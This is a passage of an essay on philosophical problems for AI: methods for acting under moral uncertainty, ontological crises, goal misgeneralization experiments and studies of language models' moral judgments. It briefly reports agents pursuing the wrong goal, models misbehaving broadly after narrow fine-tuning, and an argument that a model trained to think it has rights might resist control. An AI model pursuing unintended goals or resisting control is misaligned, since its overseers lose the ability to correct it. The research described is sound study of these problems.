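Every theory then has the same spread. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proved that only this method gives theories equal influence under two natural definitions of influence. One, from the study of elections, defines influence as how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a small increase in the credence people give it.

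The result depends on which options one includes. If the only options are ordering the eggs and refusing them, normalization makes the gap between them equally large on both views, and the AI buys the eggs because 0.6 is more than 0.4, just as it would if it followed the most likely theory. The rule does better if it covers every choice the AI could face, since eggs can then count as a minor matter under a theory and war as a serious one. But somebody has to decide how to list those choices and how much weight to give each. Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher who criticized Lockhart's version, also pointed out that fairness is something people owe to one another, and nobody can be unfair to a theory. This is a good reason to see normalization as a way of staying neutral when there is nothing to discover, rather than as a discovery about how much hens matter.

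### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. If 60 of 100 delegates cared only about humans, they would win every majority vote. Bostrom therefore proposed that delegates should bargain as if a measure with 40 percent of the votes had a 40 percent chance of passing, even though the measure with the most votes actually wins.

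Suppose the hospitals must also choose between spending a donation on a scanner and spending it on an animal shelter. For the human-only delegates, cheap eggs are worth 1 and the scanner is worth 20. For the animal delegates, avoiding the eggs is worth 10 and the shelter is worth 5. Without a deal, the human-only delegates expect 0.6 × 21 = 12.6 and the animal delegates expect 0.4 × 15 = 6. If they agree to refuse the eggs and buy the scanner, they get 20 and 10. Both sides gain, and they would still gain if the animal delegates multiplied all their figures by ten, so nobody has to compare a hen's interests with a patient's.

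Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into an exact model, using the mathematician John Nash's bargaining formula. The model removes the problem of scale, but its users must decide what happens if the delegates fail to agree, because a side that would lose less from failure gets a better deal. The result also depends on which decisions the parliament considers together, since the animal delegates would have nothing to trade if the eggs were the only issue.

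### When a tiny credence decides everything

Even if all theories shared a scale, expected choiceworthiness could give an improbable theory far too much influence. Suppose the AI has a credence of one in a million in a theory that scores ordering the eggs at −1 billion. That theory contributes −1,000 to the total, so the views the AI takes seriously no longer affect the decision. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

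In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 1 percent credence in a view on which lying is never justified. If that view makes the lie infinitely bad, its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, and the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires Doug to let ten people die. Any smaller credence above zero would give the same result. He should presumably also give some tiny credence to a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and he can't use the rule to choose between them.

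Doug could avoid this by giving absolute prohibitions a credence of exactly zero, but then no argument or evidence could ever change his mind. MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises without moral uncertainty, for example if there is a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that any solution to that case will also work here. That is a fair defence of their rule against its rivals, but a programmer still has no solution to implement. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still included among its open problems how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous effects and how to act when moral views disagree.

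They also observe that Doug's result depends on how he matches the scales. If he assumes that the two views agree about the value of a life, lying is infinitely bad. If he assumes that they agree about the badness of a lie, saving ten lives is worth many lies to a utilitarian, and he should lie as long as he gives this comparison at least one ninety-ninth of the credence he gives to the absolute prohibition. The second assumption gives the intuitive answer, but that answer depends on an exchange rate that nobody knows how to set. Normalization and the parliament limit fanaticism more directly, by tying a theory's influence to its credence, but they leave no way to account for a theory that really does raise the stakes.

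### Unsure which rule to use

Expected choiceworthiness, variance normalization and a parliament can lead to different decisions about the eggs. An AI that is unsure which is right seems to need a rule for choosing among them, and it could be unsure about that rule too. Sepielli named this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should You Look Before You Leap* (The Philosophers' Magazine). Philosophers have proposed several places to stop the regress.

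MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people act on the lowest level at which they have no doubts, even if they have none only because they never considered the question. Someone can be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level at once, and by the fourth level it is hard to understand what the uncertainty is about. This rule suits people because they get tired, but an AI that could keep track of more levels might reach a different decision about the eggs simply because it had more computing power.

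The answers might also converge. Suppose an act scores 0 under one rule and 10 under another, and every plausible way of combining those scores gives something between 2 and 8. If the next level again cuts a fifth off each end, the range shrinks to between 3.2 and 6.8, and further levels shrink it towards a single number, which an AI could calculate. But if the AI gives some credence at every level to a cautious rule that takes the lowest score, and some to a reckless rule that takes the highest, the range stays at 0 to 10. The calculation also assumes that all the rules use the same scale.

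Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman avoid the regress by holding that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident they are in it. This may be correct about what makes an act right, but the hospitals' AI cannot follow the instruction "do what the true theory requires".

Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, starts from the fact that every decision is forced, because continuing to think is also a choice. His advice, "when forced, do your best", suits an AI that must act by a deadline better than the other proposals do. But to follow it, the AI needs some idea of what its best is, and it has no further rule for deciding that.

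People who design AI face a version of the same regress. They disagree about which moral decisions an AI should make, and then about which method for settling that disagreement to build into it. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that existing ways of stopping the regress are either too arbitrary for AI design or too hard to implement, and proposes a new strategy.

By itself, the regress shows only that action needs a starting point for which the agent has no further argument, and this doesn't lead back to metaphilosophy. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895, in a story about a tortoise who accepts an argument's premises but demands an extra premise to justify drawing the conclusion, then another to justify using that one, and so on. People can do arithmetic without first answering the tortoise. MacAskill and colleagues note that even the principle "deal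 with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who reject it.

But almost everyone accepts the same basic steps in logic, whereas people dispute the starting points for moral uncertainty, and different starting points lead to different decisions. Someone has to choose one and be able to notice later if the choice was bad. An AI that judged expected choiceworthiness only by expected choiceworthiness would be like the buyer's system in the $100 million negotiation, which reviewed its decision by its own faulty standard and found nothing to correct. So moral uncertainty is linked to metaphilosophy because someone has to choose well among starting points, not because of the regress.

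### Where the methods came from and where they went

Little of this mathematics was new. Philosophers got further each time because they recognized an old problem in a new setting. Expected choiceworthiness is the expected value formula that grew out of the problem of points, with moral theories in place of rounds. Lockhart's rule resembles an election in which voters score candidates from 0 to 10, and variance normalization uses z-scores from statistics. Economists already knew the problem of scale from trying to compare how strongly different people want things.

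MacAskill also put these methods to use in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose someone is unsure which theory is correct and faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. Leaving the $1,000 is better by $979,000 on the evidential calculation, while taking it is better by $1,000 on the causal one. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness therefore leaves the $1,000 unless their credence in causal decision theory is above 979/980, or about 99.9 percent. The problem of scale is much smaller here because both calculations are in dollars. Harris makes a similar point about theories of how much risk to take, which agree about the value of outcomes that are certain and disagree only about gambles. It is less clear that the methods would help with anthropic bets, where people can be unsure whether to add or average people's gains.

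MacAskill also used them to work out what research in moral philosophy is worth. In the case of the eggs, the AI gets 0 by refusing. If it could first learn for certain which view was true, it would order the eggs only if hens did not matter, for an expected value of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.6 to the AI. A machine could use this calculation to decide when to stop and consult a philosopher. These general lessons carried over to other choices under uncertainty about what one ought to do, but not to philosophical questions in general.

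### Moral uncertainty in machines

Programmers can easily write these rules into software, but most have supplied the credences themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes agents that learn a compromise between several theories while their credences stay fixed, and leaves open how an agent could revise its credences from experience. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) uses expected choiceworthiness to combine AI models built on different ethical theories. For some theories, the system uses only the order of the options, because a model's probability that an act is wrong doesn't measure how wrong the act is. The planning system in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can rank one theory above another, but if its users are unsure and leave the theories tied, it needs another mechanism to decide whether someone should steal insulin or wait.

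Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let an agent's credences in moral theories change with the situation, because a theory about consequences deserves less trust when nobody can predict them. This violates the seemingly obvious principle that if every theory prefers one act to another, the agent should too. Suppose act A scores 10 on a consequence-based theory and 2 on a duty-based one, while act B scores 9 and 1. A is better on both. But if A's effects are hard to predict, the agent might give the consequence-based theory a credence of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Weighting the scores by credence gives A a total of 2.8 and B a total of 8.2. Szabo and Modgil treat this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses in the combined data, and conclude that the principle is unreliable when context matters. One could also conclude that the agent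 should have included its doubts about A's effects in A's scores.

Language models learn about moral theories from text, so they could in principle form their own credences. *MoralReason* (2025) trains them on 680 ambiguous scenarios with sample reasoning from utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and rewards both the decision and the reasoning. The trained models can apply a given framework to new cases. This ability provides the scores needed to calculate expected choiceworthiness, but not the credences. *MET* (2026) instead prompts a model to select an approach for each situation, such as committing to one theory, comparing several, following the most probable, maximizing expected value or choosing the least harmful outcome. The model then decides where to stop the regress, guided only by its training.

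Other researchers have measured how uncertain models are. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most models of the time gave very mixed answers to ambiguous scenarios, but some favoured one side by about 80 to 20. Later studies found models more decisive than people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered a coin flip as a way to choose between patients. Language models expressed indecision far less often than people did, and further training on a small number of human decisions only partly corrected this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a measure of how often answers fall near the boundary between two choices. People scored 0.6, while Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored at most 0.2. The study interprets the models' lower scores as overconfidence.

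Asking a model how sure it is does not help much. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers that this small model gave to trolley problems, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Several stated that there was no one right answer and made no choice, yet reported a confidence of 8.

However, decisive answers are weak evidence of overconfidence. The hospitals' AI is only 40 percent confident that hens matter, but it should still refuse the eggs every time if the order scores −10 on that view. A model that splits its answers 80 to 20 may just be unsure what the question means. A better test would raise the stakes for the less likely theory and see whether the answer changes. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the AI should switch from buying to refusing when the harm to the hens exceeds 1.5 times the benefit to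 the hospitals. A model that kept buying no matter how much the hens suffered would be following only the theory it considers more likely, whatever confidence it reported.

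## Keeping a goal when the model of the world changes

The hospitals' AI could weigh the suffering of hens only because its model of the world contained hens. Suppose it later adopts a better model that contains only particles and fields. Philosophers call the things a theory treats as real its ontology, so researchers call this change an ontological shift and the trouble it causes an ontological crisis. Nobody has a general way for an AI to get through such a crisis, but researchers have made measurable progress on simplified versions in corridors, mazes and video games.

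### Diamonds in a world without atoms

*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, describes an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know that diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but not what is inside an atom. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a basic object labeled 6, and the AI counts the 6s that bond to exactly four other 6s. Physicists then discover protons, neutrons and electrons. The improved model has no objects labeled 6, so the count stays at zero whatever the AI does.

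People would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. Nobody has a formula that would make an AI do the same. An AI that could only consider worlds of indivisible atoms might instead explain the new experiments by supposing that it lives in a simulation, run on a vast computer made of indivisible atoms, and then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

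Even the sensible translation leaves open whether carbon-14 diamonds count. Carbon-14 has six protons and bonds like ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The programmers had never heard of neutrons, so their original goal doesn't settle the question. The article compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People were used to valuing whole human minds, then learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. More brain research won't settle whether those parts are enough, so translating a goal can require a moral decision.

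The AI may not be able to ask its programmers what they meant, because its description of a programmer also belongs to the old model. If that description mentions carbon atoms, the AI may not find anyone who fits it. The AI could face a milder version of the problem long before it discovered any new physics, since adopting a more efficient way of representing diamonds would also change its model.

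### A corridor with an extra square

Peter de Blanc, who worked at the institute that later became MIRI, proposed a method for very simple models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk through the end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

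De Blanc's method has four steps:

1. Write each model as a list of states. One table for each action gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a further table gives the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Choose a map from the new states to the old ones, and another map back. A map can divide a state among several others by giving each a probability.
3. Use each model to predict what happens in the other, and add up penalties for bad predictions. Adjust both maps until no small change reduces the total.
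4. Give each new state the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

The third step matters most. Suppose the agent moves right from new square 2 to the middle square. To predict this with the old model, one translates new square 2 into old square 2, moves right to old square 3, and translates back. With the best maps de Blanc found, this gives the middle square a probability of only 0.283 and new square 4 a probability of 0.715. The penalty is the natural logarithm of 1/0.283, or about 1.26. No pair of maps can avoid all penalties, because the old model has too few states to reproduce everything that happens in the new one.

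The results for de Blanc's goal and for a different goal, standing on old square 2, are:

| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end, as most people would expect. But there is no good reason for the middle square's value of 0.503 under the other goal. Perhaps the owner wanted the agent one step from the left-hand door, to greet visitors. The middle square is two steps away, so it should be worth nothing. Or perhaps sunlight fell on the second quarter of the corridor and the agent was supposed to charge its battery there. Half of the middle square would then be sunny, so 0.5 would be right, but only three quarters of new square 2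 would be sunny, so its value should be 0.75 instead of 1. The method gives the same answer in both cases because it compares only the layouts of the corridors, which don't show why anyone chose the goal.

The last 0.003 is even odder. The corridor is the same from either end, so the difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is probably an accident of the search. Yet an agent that maximized these values would prefer the middle square to a 50-50 gamble between new square 2 and a worthless square.

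De Blanc intended his work as a starting point. He called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. His search also found several competing pairs of maps, and he reported the best from ten runs.

### Concepts that are sure to survive

Some goals can be carried over to a new model without an arbitrary choice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different concepts. They prove that one agent can be certain of finding its concept in the other's model only if the concept can be worked out from any single part of the system and, once the concept is known, one part gives no further information about another.

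The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in every corner of the room, and once you know that reading, examining the molecules in one corner gives you no more information about those in another. An AI with the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature could therefore expect to find temperature in another model that explained the same observations.

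The first condition is necessary because the other agent might have only one concept, a complete description of one corner, and from that it could recover only what can be inferred from that corner.

This improves on de Blanc's method because it identifies concepts that are safe to build goals on. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models make the same predictions, whereas an ontological crisis often starts when a new model predicts better than the old one. They also show that such concepts do not always exist. Even when some do, they may not include the things people care about.

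### People have the same problem

Dai argues in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that people haven't solved this problem for themselves. In everyday thinking, they divide the world into themselves, other people and things. Pain works like a label on a person, and being selfish only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Physics has no such labels, so an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

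People mostly avoid the crisis by keeping their everyday model and using physics only to make particular predictions. Dai thought this was clever, because nobody has to decide which movements of particles count as pain. One reader said that learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made them any harder to eat. But the approach works only if everyday categories fit the world. Dai doubted that it would still work if people had countless copies or merged into group minds. Another reader asked how a democracy could count everyone's views equally once people can copy themselves.

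Present-day cases also include the question of when a fetus begins to feel pain that matters morally, and perhaps the long argument about free will. One reader observed that when people learn they are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will, and others give up the idea.

People may also pass their confusion on to machines. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* that AI systems need not identify with a single running copy or fear its end as people fear death, but may do so because people shape them in their own image.

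Dai hoped that treating the self, pain and other puzzles as cases of one problem would lead to a single procedure for moving values from any model to any other. That would be a very valuable general lesson. He also warned that no principled procedure may exist, since evolution put the human model together piecemeal. One reader objected that there are instead too many solutions. If a robot built to collect coins only has to keep collecting them in its old surroundings, countless goals meet that requirement.

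### Several heirs for one concept

Armstrong, whose theory replaced Sleeping Beauty's beliefs with her choices, later joined a company called Aligned AI to work on this problem of too many solutions. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the concepts that define a goal no longer have a clear meaning. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the remedy as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from one context to a more general one.

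In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong explained that an old concept can have one successor, several, or none. Energy in Newton's physics has one clear successor in Einstein's. The everyday idea of temperature has two, a physical quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. The ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics. Armstrong doesn't believe human values have a true essence that a correct extension would have to match, so he wants an AI to find an acceptable extension.

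Suppose programmers train an AI on photographs of smiling people with the word HAPPY across them and unsmiling people with the word SAD. Sorting by faces and sorting by words fit these examples equally well. The AI then sees a smiling face with the word SAD. Under his proposal, the AI should construct both rules, notice that they disagree about the new picture, and either act in a way that is acceptable under both or ask a person which one they meant.

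The new images matter because they narrow the possible rules. For example, the original images might each show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that could sort the images. If the AI later sees images with a zero above a one, it should separate the upper digit from the lower one. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate left from right. Armstrong said he understood this only after working on image classification, which is evidence for the problem-first approach.

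When nobody is available to answer, the AI could add up the logarithms of the values that each candidate goal gives to an outcome. An outcome worth 10 on both goals then beats one worth 19 on the first and 1 on the second, although both total 20. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that no such compromise exists between opposites. For example, "I want money in my bank account" could be extended so that more money is always good, or so that more money becomes bad after a certain date. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence, and that his cautious rule was only a placeholder. This reply is adequate for bank balances but helps less with embryos, which Armstrong gave as a hard case for human rights, because people on both sides of that dispute have reasons.

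### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of these ideas uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the monsters skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their abilities but pursued the wrong goal.

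More varied training largely prevented the problem. Agents did much better when just 2 percent of training levels had the coin in a random place. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch coins from any position. But this remedy requires designers to know in advance which features that appear together in training might later appear separately.

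Researchers first tried to do without that knowledge when working with images. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, a method that trains one network to give several answers. All the answers must fit the labelled examples, and training penalizes the network if its answers for new, unlabelled images depend on one another. A person then needs only a few labels to choose among the answers. One test used photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land, so a network could sort them by background without learning about birds.

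Aligned AI turned the smiling faces into a benchmark called HappyFaces. An algorithm has to learn both the face rule and the word rule, with as few conflicting images as possible among its unlabelled examples. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5 percent accuracy when 10 percent of the unlabelled images were conflicting, though mostly random answers can score 75 percent on this test. DivDis worked best when about half the images were conflicting. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that every method it tested had more trouble separating the features as the share of conflicting images fell below half.

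Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, then took Aligned AI's approach back to the game. Their agent learned from 50 new levels, without any rewards, that "get the coin" and "go right" can come apart. One version pursued the average of both goals. Another showed a person two pictures, one for each goal, and asked which was correct. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place:

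| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both goals | 65.42% |
| Asks one question | 71.70% |

The claim in the paper's subtitle that the problem is solved is too strong. The last agent closed only about 36 percent of the gap between always moving right and a perfect score. There is no comparison with an agent that had received rewards for coins in random places, so it is unclear how much better any agent could do. The algorithm is also proprietary, and outsiders can't see which part of the image method helped in the game. Still, the gain from a single answer by a person was large, at more than six percentage points.

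### What researchers have found since 2025

A later study of mazes, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), explains why a few unusual levels may not be enough to teach the intended goal. If the cheese is in the corner of the maze 99 percent of the time, a mouse that always runs to the corner earns almost the highest possible reward, so ordinary training has little left to correct. In two of the study's three games, standard training went wrong until the intended goal and the mistaken one required different behavior in about 10 percent of levels. In the third, about 1 percent was enough.

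Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward the agent received and the most it could have received. A mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that selects for high regret will keep choosing such levels. They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents the mistake. In practice it worked well even when only 1 percent of levels put the cheese outside the corner. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the highest possible reward badly. The method also needs a reliable reward in the cases where the two goals call for different actions, so somebody must already know what the intended goal means there.

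Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what agents do when training leaves their goal open. They trained 108 agents to fetch one object, or one object and then another, and tested their choices between every pair of 24 objects, some with new shapes and colours. For 89.73 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training survived the second, and reversing the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably.

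The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in 2021, when an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. So agents may extend a goal consistently, but in a way that depends on training details that nobody chose for this purpose.

Perfect training labels would not remove the ambiguity. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an AI that has seen only correct labels may have learned either to give the correct label or to give the label its trainers would give. The two goals produce the same behaviour until the AI meets a case that its trainers would get wrong.

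Language models can also extend their training in surprising directions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which further training on one narrow subject made a model misbehave much more broadly. With moral concepts, the problem is often that models adapt too little. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that each reasoned in almost the same way about every dilemma, whereas people vary their reasoning. Some also gave sophisticated justifications for choices typical of much simpler moral thinking. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of six kinds of action in different contexts. Models agreed with people about 57 to 63 percent of the time when a separate procedure first identified the relevant features of the context, roughly twice as often as when they answered directly. The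 models therefore needed help identifying which features matter, which is a large part of extending a concept.

### Tests without an answer key

All the game experiments with a clear measure of success rely on a designer who knows the answer. The coin was the goal because Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching it. Their maze with the gem and the line is closer to philosophy, because nothing in the training made either choice correct. They could report which one the agent chose, but they could call the choice a mistake only by assuming that somebody had wanted the agent to go to lines.

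The usual thought experiments have a similar weakness. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (Bayesian Investor, 2018) criticizes writers for choosing crises with fairly obvious resolutions, and offers one that its author does not know how to resolve. Nearly everyone agrees that a diamond maximizer should look for nuclei with six protons, but it is harder to decide how a goal should treat carbon-14 or chimpanzees.

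A method that did well in CoinRun, however sophisticated, might therefore fail on such cases because it lacks information. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the information would come from if an AI could learn our values from a small set of answers to factual questions. One reader answered that it would come from assuming that a true boundary exists. That assumption is safe for coins, but if Armstrong is right that human values have no true essence, it is unsafe for many of the concepts that matter most.

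Filan asked Armstrong whether work on happy faces would help anyone extend a concept like legal equality. Armstrong said that this was a practical question, and that if he knew the answer he would already have a decent theory. So far the method has carried over from pictures to a game, and in both cases people could easily recognize the two candidate goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith holds that philosophy consists largely of extending concepts to new cases. If he is right, going from the game to philosophy is a much larger step than going from pictures to the game.

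People could still score parts of a harder test. Armstrong's examples suggest mixing concepts that have one successor, several or none, and seeing whether an AI can tell which is which. An AI that always produced two candidates would do well on temperature and badly on energy. The test would also need distinctions that its designers had not listed beforehand. It would need invented cases too, because language models have already been trained on what people say about chimpanzees and embryos. And it should compare a model's actions with its explanations, because a model can describe a careful extension of a concept but act on a crude one.

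Suppose a cooperative's rules give every member one vote, and one member makes a thousand working copies of her mind. Until then, "one member, one vote" also meant one vote for each body, each life history and each independent opinion. The copies have separate bodies, a shared past and, for the first few minutes, identical opinions. Graders could check whether an AI notices that these readings no longer all give the same number of votes, and whether it asks what the members wanted the rule to protect. If the AI proposed a new reading, the graders would have to judge its merits themselves.

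## Questions that were on nobody's list

Whoever writes a test about copied voters has already noticed that copying minds raises a question about voting. An advanced AI may also meet philosophical questions that nobody noticed in advance. This possibility is the basis of an argument against preparing AI by working through a list of subproblems:

1. An advanced AI will meet philosophical questions that nobody has foreseen.
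2. Solutions to the problems on a list need not cover those questions.
3. Some mistakes about them may be permanent.
4. So solving the problems on a list is not enough to prepare an AI for philosophy.

An example from 2025 shows how a mistake could become permanent. An AI commits itself irrevocably to do whatever a perfectly wise version of its present self would want. It has to define "perfectly wise", so it specifies a reasoner with its present hypotheses and rules for assigning probabilities. Later it rejects those rules and knows that the definition was wrong, but it is still bound by it.

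### Failing on a whole class of problems

Dai made a version of this argument in 2019, in the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Dai objected to checking models of philosophical reasoning against one another because the models could fail on "entire classes of philosophical problems" that nobody had noticed.

His essay gives a reason to expect this. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, judging existing ones, and gradually changing how one does both in response to the arguments one has met. Developers might be able to train an AI to judge arguments, but they have far fewer examples of people coming up with important new ideas, and nobody can record the gradual change because it happens inside people's heads. In 1959, a system that could only judge arguments might have ranked everything written on rational choice without ever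 thinking of Newcomb's problem.

Dai also describes philosophy as the way people cope with distributional shift, which is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it later encounters. People sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system may just give a confident answer. One reader thought ordinary statistics could explain the feeling. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times is almost sure it always will. When it lands tails, they spread their belief over many possibilities and become cautious until they know more.

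That explains surprise about coins, because the person already had a list of things the coin might do, but it doesn't explain how someone first thinks to ask whether a copied mind should have its own vote. No observation has contradicted that person's expectations, and they may know every fact about the copies.

### What four lists contained

Lists of problems written some years ago provide a partial test of the first premise. Dai wrote one, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019), because he suspected that philosophers didn't know how much there was for them to do. He included only problems that had come up in his own thinking, such as logical counterfactuals, ethics in an infinite universe, the fair distribution of what AI produces, and how two AI systems that merge should combine their preferences. He also asked what correct philosophical reasoning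 is, and whether people would use their share of the benefits well if they relied on their own philosophical judgment.

Readers immediately named other problems. One most wanted to know when people should be happy about an AI takeover and when they should be sad. Another reader's list was "almost entirely disjoint" from Dai's. It started with what it means for a system to have goals, and it included whether people can always divide difficult thinking into smaller pieces, an assumption behind some safety plans. Dai replied that he had meant to add something like that last question but forgot.

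The philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford wrote a much longer list in November 2024. It covers the long-term future, the kinds of mind that matter morally, the risks of AI, and general subjects such as moral uncertainty and anthropics. One section is about living alongside "digital minds". Its questions include whether people may create minds that value serving humanity above their own welfare, and whether methods of controlling AI conflict with treating it ethically. Another is whether false beliefs about such minds could soon become locked in.

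In June 2025 another researcher listed eight topics that AI systems should understand better before they make irreversible decisions. A topic qualified if it affects what counts as a catastrophic mistake and people have no objective way to check the answers. The list includes metaphilosophy, decision theory, anthropics and the question of what basically exists. Most of the examples concern cooperation between distant agents that can't communicate but can predict one another, which was the subject this researcher knew best. One entry, "unawareness", is about how to choose when you haven't thought of all the possibilities, so in a sense it covers topics missing from the list. It includes the question of whether people can learn anything about undiscovered hypotheses from their past discoveries.

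Dai compiled a further list in November 2025, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, of problems he had tried to make other people see. The four lists differ on two subjects that had become pressing by 2026:

| List | Moral status of AI | Manipulation by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, 2019 | no entry | no entry |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2024 | a whole section | no heading, but a warning about superhuman persuasion |
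| Topics to settle before irreversible decisions, June 2025 | no entry | one question, about telling progress from manipulation |
| Dai, November 2025 | no entry | an entry |

The gaps in the table mostly show that people leave out questions that they or others have already thought of. The Oxford philosophers cite work from 2011 and 2015 on what people would owe to AI. Dai was already worried in 2019 that an obedient AI could corrupt its user's judgment, though he left manipulation off that year's list.

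Low overlap between lists suggests that many problems are missing from all of them. Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake contains by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two catches of ten have one fish in common, the lake probably holds about 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100. By the same arithmetic, two philosophers who each name ten problems and agree on only one have probably missed about 80. The estimate is too high if they have different interests, as Dai and his reader did, and too low if they tend to overlook the same problems.

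Seven years is also a short time for such a test. Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has nothing like Newcomb's problem, which nobody thought of for another half century. Work on known problems also raises new ones, as Dai found with UDT. So the first premise is probably true, but the longer history of philosophy supports it better than these recent lists do.

### A question that was on a list

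In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a document about the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. It includes the sentence "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient". A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attacked this approach in September in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He maintains that AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. He argues that a system trained to think it might be conscious and have rights would act as though it were entitled to them, and that controlling it may be impossible. He wants companies and the public to agree on rules for training documents before these systems become integral to society. He repeated his objections in a podcast interview, which TechSpot covered in December in *Anthropic wants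 to protect its AI's feelings*.

The Oxford philosophers had put this question on their list 22 months earlier, when they asked how far safety methods conflict with the ethical treatment of AI, and whether people should work out moral criteria before such minds arrive. Nobody had answered it by the time a company had to decide what to write, which is a reason to work more on listed problems and to start earlier.

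The dispute also shows how an old question can lead to a new one. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether machines could be conscious. What a developer should tell a machine about its moral status is a separate question, which became practical only when companies began training models on written descriptions of the character they wanted. A settled theory of consciousness would help answer it, but even people who agreed that Claude had a 10 percent chance of being conscious could disagree about whether to tell it so.

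### A list can set priorities

The simplest reply to the argument is that nobody needs a complete list. This reply accepts all three premises and denies only that a list has to be sufficient to be useful. A city on a river should prepare for floods even if it can't foresee every other disaster. The Oxford philosophers say their list does not cover everything they would like to see. They chose questions that matter for deciding how to do the most good, that people could make progress on, and that others might not study.

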